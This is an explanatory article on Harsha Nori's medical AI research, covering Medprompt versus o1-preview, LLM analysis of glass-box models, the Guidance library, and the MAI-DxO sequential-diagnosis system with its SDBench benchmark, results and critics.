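
OpenAI's o1-preview, a model released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering, soon broke Medprompt's MedQA record. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and cost less to run than the original Medprompt setup.

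They then tried the parts of Medprompt separately. Adding five worked examples significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score, perhaps because the examples confused the model. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Only voting improved scores on every benchmark. o1-preview already reasons before it answers, so it had less to gain from a prompt designed to make it reason.

Voting is expensive, however. Nori and his coauthors estimated that answering all 1,273 MedQA questions would cost about $5 with the cheaper GPT-4o and a few examples, $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt, and $500 with o1-preview and five votes. Accuracy was 88%, 92% and 96%, in that order. Medprompt was still useful for someone on a limited budget.

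This time Nori and his co-authors could better rule out memorization, because they tested o1-preview on 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, held after the model's training data ended. The model scored 98.2% in Japanese, and the exam's pass mark is around 80%.

Nori and colleagues concluded that many medical benchmarks were close to saturation, with little room for the best models to score higher. Some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, so 96% may be near the highest meaningful score. But on the Self Assessment for Step 3 of the USMLE, o1-preview scored only 80.7%, slightly below GPT-4's 81.3% in 2023.

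### Using language models to read EBMs

While testing language models, Nori also used them to work with glass-box models such as EBMs. An EBM adds up separate curves, so a language model can process one curve at a time and then combine the results into a summary of the whole model. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, including Nori and Caruana, described this approach in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023) and demonstrated it on several healthcare examples. They used the language model to look for patterns that contradict existing knowledge, suggest reasons for them and propose ways to remove them.

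This could help when people overlook an odd curve, as most of the data scientists in Kaur's study did. But a language model that flags asthma in a pneumonia model might be drawing on medical knowledge, or it might be repeating Caruana's well-known story, which it had memorized. Unfamiliar data with deliberate errors would be a better test.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a similar test on black-box models. The language model could only submit invented patients and see the predictions, yet it found the planted flaw in 96% of runs. The test covered only 24 flawed models, three times each, and a script written for the purpose also found nearly every flaw. The language model's descriptions were accurate, but with a median of 128 terms they were too long for a doctor to take in at a glance, so an EBM's curves are still easier to read.

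### Guidance

Software that uses a language model often needs its output in an exact format, such as a date or one of four letters. Guidance, the open-source library that Nori worked on while at Aether, enforces such formats. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Guidance can change those probabilities as the model writes to rule out tokens that would break the format. According to Microsoft Research, developers write the rules in ordinary Python. They can also alternate between fixed text, generated text and calls to other software.

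The March 2023 exam study had used a simple form of the same idea. Nori and his co-authors added 25 to the model's internal scores for the tokens A, B, C and D. Because the scores are logarithmic, this multiplied the odds of each letter against any token outside the four by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The model was then practically certain to answer with one of the four letters, though not necessarily the right one. Guidance can likewise guarantee the form of an answer but not that it is correct.

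In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori and colleagues suggested that building this kind of control into a model's training might make the model even more capable.

### What exam questions leave out

In a medical exam question, someone has already interviewed the patient, chosen the tests and written up the findings that matter, and the correct answer is among the options. A doctor in a clinic has to do all of this before working out the answer, and a model that is good at the last step may be bad at the earlier ones.

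In the March 2023 tests, GPT-4 often correctly answered questions that referred to images, using the text alone. The Self Assessments had 314 questions that referred to an image or graph, which the text-only model could not see. It got about 70% of them right, and about 80% of the similar questions in the Sample Exam. One question described a man with ten years of heartburn and included a photograph of the oesophagus. GPT-4 correctly chose the most common cause of acid reflux from the written history. Nori and his co-authors attributed such results to logical reasoning and test-taking strategies.

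Nori and colleagues acknowledged at the time that multiple-choice questions were only part of the exam. Step 3 also has 13 computer simulations in which candidates manage a patient's care as the case develops, and the study did not measure GPT-4's performance on anything similar. In one unscored demonstration conversation about a man with blood in his urine, the researchers asked GPT-4 what further information and tests would help and in what order. It suggested a fuller history, a more detailed urine test and a blood test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection.

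They also warned that the exam results did not show GPT-4 was ready for use with patients. It could recommend the wrong tests, leave out important facts or invent false ones, and its fluent writing made such errors hard to spot. Small changes in a prompt could change its advice, and nobody knew much about its biases in healthcare. They urged "extreme caution" in high-stakes uses and said that experts must check its output. In the Medprompt paper, Nori and colleagues added that better prompting might make the remaining errors even harder to detect.

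Later tests on clinical records support this caution. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, an evaluation of 95 language models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday clinical documentation. In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft AI used the SDBench benchmark to test whether a model can decide what to ask a patient next, which BRIDGE does not test. SDBench makes the model request each finding before it names a disease.

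## Step-by-step diagnosis at Microsoft AI, 2025 to 2026

On June 26, 2025, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The same day, researchers at Microsoft AI gave MAI-DxO a three-sentence summary. The only other finding it included was thickened soft tissue at the back of the abdomen, in the middle of the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels. MAI-DxO had to ask for everything else before naming the disease.

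The full exchange appears in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues that introduced MAI-DxO and the benchmark SDBench. The first six of its 15 authors, including Nori, Scott Lundberg and Marco Tulio Ribeiro, contributed equally. Dominic King and Eric Horvitz were also authors.

SDBench contains 304 consecutive cases from a series in which the journal presents difficult diagnoses for teaching. The answers range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour. Earlier studies used cases from the same series but put the findings into a single prompt and asked for a list of likely diagnoses. King told Lapid that no patient had ever come to see him with "a nice summary" like this.

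### How SDBench works

At each turn, a doctor or an AI can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO asked the woman 15 questions in three rounds, about her symptoms, medicines, family, work and earlier scans. It then ranked three possible causes: IgG4-related disease (an immune condition that can thicken tissue), Erdheim-Chester disease (in which certain immune cells build up in bones and organs) and lymphoma.

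MAI-DxO first ordered some cheap blood tests. The woman's IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease became the leading diagnosis. MAI-DxO then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation, and all three results supported that diagnosis. When the software prompted it to confirm, MAI-DxO gave the same answer, which was correct.

The replies came from the Gatekeeper, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) with access to the whole case file, including the diagnosis. Following rules that doctors wrote, it reveals a finding only when someone asks for it, does not interpret results, and rejects vague requests such as "blood work".

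People often ask for things that the published case does not mention. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this suggested that the question was irrelevant to the diagnosis and discouraged other reasonable lines of investigation. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without saying that it is invented.

To check for leaks, a panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and, after discussion, decided that none had given away the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the Gatekeeper follows its rules, but weaker evidence that its invented results are realistic, since nobody knows what those tests would have shown. In the woman's case, the IgG4 level, the biopsy report and the X-rays were invented, while the other blood results were real.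 Among the tests that settled the diagnosis, only the mutation result was real. Real biopsies can be ambiguous, but a model that knows the diagnosis may invent a textbook result. The doctors being evaluated used the same Gatekeeper, but a clear result helps only those who think to order the right test.

A second language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A 5 means the diagnosis matches the published one or is more specific. A 4 means the main disease is right but a detail is missing, and a 3 means the diagnosis has a serious error, such as the wrong cause. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct because the patient's care would stay largely the same.

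The Judge runs on o3, the OpenAI model that the best version of MAI-DxO also used, so it might have favoured answers from the same model. To test the Judge, Microsoft's doctors graded 56 of MAI-DxO's answers and 56 from human doctors. They disagreed with the Judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

SDBench also tracks the cost of each case. Consecutive questions count as one $300 visit, so the woman's 15 questions cost $300. For each test, a language model finds the standard billing code, and the software looks up the price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. Tracking the cost discourages a system from ordering every available scan. The cost is also a rough stand-in for burdens that SDBench does not measure directly, such as discomfort and waiting time.

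### How MAI-DxO decides

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and software around an existing language model. The model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could prove it wrong.
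- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. In the woman's case, Dr. Challenger pointed out that signs of disease in the bones would favour Erdheim-Chester. The panel still ordered the IgG4 test first because it was quicker and cheaper.

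Dr. Hypothesis is supposed to update its probabilities using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each disease's old probability by the chance of seeing the new finding if the patient has that disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel gives IgG4-related disease a probability of 50%, Erdheim-Chester 30% and lymphoma 20%, and that a normal IgG4 level occurs in 30% of patients with the first disease and 95% of those with either of the others. If the level is normal, the products are 0.15, 0.285 and 0.19. Dividing each by their total gives 24%, 46% and 30%, which puts the diseases in the same order as MAI-DxO's second list.

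Researchers, including Horvitz in the 1980s and 1990s, had already built diagnostic systems on this kind of mathematics. Some reached expert level in narrow fields, but they were hard to build because experts had to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases. MAI-DxO gets its estimates from the language model instead, which is much easier. Those estimates may be poorly calibrated, and SDBench measures only accuracy and cost, not calibration.

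The panel's notes let a doctor follow its argument, but they do not make MAI-DxO a glass-box model like an EBM.

Nori and colleagues give an example of how the panel can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With a plain prompt, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Dr. Hypothesis considered poisons available in the hospital from the first round, so the panel asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed this, at a total cost of $795.

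### The 2025 results

The researchers held back the latest 56 cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended. The AI systems attempted all 304 cases, and the doctors attempted only those 56.

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
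| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI systems tended to do slightly better on the hidden cases than on the full set, so the doctors were probably not given unusually hard cases. This result also suggests that memorization did not produce the high scores.

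With o3, the budgeted setting cut costs by 69% but raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Even without a budget, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The researchers reached 85.5% accuracy by running several panels independently and having another panel choose the best diagnosis. This cost about 2.4 times as much as the doctors' work-ups, while the budgeted setting cost less than the work-ups did.

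The team developed MAI-DxO mainly with GPT-4.1, but it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. Weaker models gained more, and the team thought this was because the panel helped them avoid errors such as settling on a diagnosis too early.

The 21 doctors worked in the United States or the United Kingdom and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors, and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the researchers worried that doctors would find the original cases or get hints from AI-written search summaries. The best doctor scored 41%.

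The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* drew attention to these conditions and noted that the doctors also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. In ordinary practice, a generalist with a baffling case would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors may also have hurried. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

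### The *Science* paper

The peer-reviewed version came out in *Science* on October 22, 2026. It compared MAI-DxO with doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, and included a second set of cases made from 325 emergency department admission records. According to ICT&amp;health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83.2% of the journal cases right, compared with 36.1% for generalists with reference material. On the emergency records, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%.

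박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors without references scored 22% on the journal cases. So the critics were right that the original rules had held doctors back, but reference material closed only about a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. If any doctors found the original cases online, that would have raised their scores, so it cannot explain why MAI-DxO did better.

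The emergency records partly address another objection, that MAI-DxO might be good only at the rare diseases medical journals tend to publish. But they also suggest that the panel matters less than the headline results imply. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, compared the models with and without the panel. On the journal cases, GPT-5 scored 78.9% alone and about four points more with MAI-DxO. On the emergency records, MAI-DxO made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy or cost, so most of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors there probably came from GPT-5.

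The newer GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern. MAI-DxO raised its score on the journal cases from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency records GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to almost 69% on the journal cases, still well below GPT-5 alone. Microsoft's researchers said that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score. That may explain part of the pattern, but GPT-5.5 gained nothing on the emergency records even though it got about 15% of them wrong.

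The savings also depend on the comparison. With GPT-5 alone, each journal case cost about $8,400, and MAI-DxO reduced this by about $3,000. These sums are almost certainly estimates for tests and visits, although Сизов describes them as the cost of running the AI. In the preprint, running the model cost about 15 cents per case. Lapid reported that work-ups cost less with MAI-DxO than with human doctors. This probably refers to a budgeted setting, because the resulting figure of roughly $5,400 per case is well above what doctors spent in the 2025 study.

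Microsoft plans to release SDBench's evaluation code and cost estimator to researchers, according to 박. This would let outside groups test newer models and check how much the results depend on the Gatekeeper and the price list.

### What remains disputed

Nobody has yet shown that MAI-DxO improves patients' health, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The Gatekeeper gives clear answers in medical language, while real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and may be too ill to talk. ICT&amp;health also cautions that success in a structured test may not carry over to everyday care, citing earlier research in which general-purpose chatbots diagnosed poorly.

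A second problem is that none of the 304 journal cases involves a healthy person or someone with a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that this kept them from measuring false positives, or diagnoses of diseases that patients do not have. Such errors could matter a great deal in primary care, where many patients need only reassurance. A system that has learned to look for rare diseases might order a biopsy for an ordinary backache. The emergency records are probably closer to everyday medicine, but as admission records they may leave out people the hospital sent home.

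Critics also object to the choice of doctors. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) noted that the comparison did not include specialists working together, who would normally handle cases this difficult. The preprint acknowledged that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of cases, and raised the question of whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. Comparing MAI-DxO with one generalist is useful for a remote clinic that has only one, but MAI-DxO would have to beat a hospital team to support a claim that AI is better than medicine at its best.

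### Nori's public statements

Nori and King made a broad claim when they announced MAI-DxO in June 2025. In their post, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, they described the benchmark as "cases that expert physicians struggle to answer", as quoted by The Stack. The doctors in the study were experienced but did not specialize in the diseases they had to diagnose.

In the preprint, Nori and his coauthors were more cautious. They wrote that their results did not yet establish that MAI-DxO works in real clinical decisions, and they called for tests in everyday care. They thought such systems could help most where doctors are scarce, and might make it possible to assess patients by smartphone. They said this would require proven safety, regulatory clearance and protection for patients' data.

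Microsoft AI used "medical superintelligence" again in the title of its October 2026 announcement. According to Сизов, the company defines the term as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and coordinating care. By that definition, the *Science* results are at most an early step, since the study did not include a health system.

In October 2026, Nori told Lapid that the team was measuring the AI system's accuracy and also "how judiciously and carefully it goes through a diagnostic work-up". But SDBench measures this mainly by cost, and a cheap test can still be painful, risky or slow.

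### Tests in hospitals

Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will involve real patients. Lapid reported that it will test how well MAI-DxO can judge which people in emergency department waiting rooms need care most urgently. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. King expects it to be the largest study of its kind, according to Сизов.

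The design protects patients from the system's mistakes, and it should include people with minor complaints, who are missing from the journal cases. But MAI-DxO will not direct anyone's treatment, so the study cannot directly show whether patients would do better if doctors followed its advice. Google has already run a study with Beth Israel in which its diagnostic system, AMIE, talked to patients during real visits while doctors supervised.

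Microsoft is also working with the Mayo Clinic to train a foundation model for healthcare, a general model that many medical tools can be built on. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the company plans to release it in 2027.
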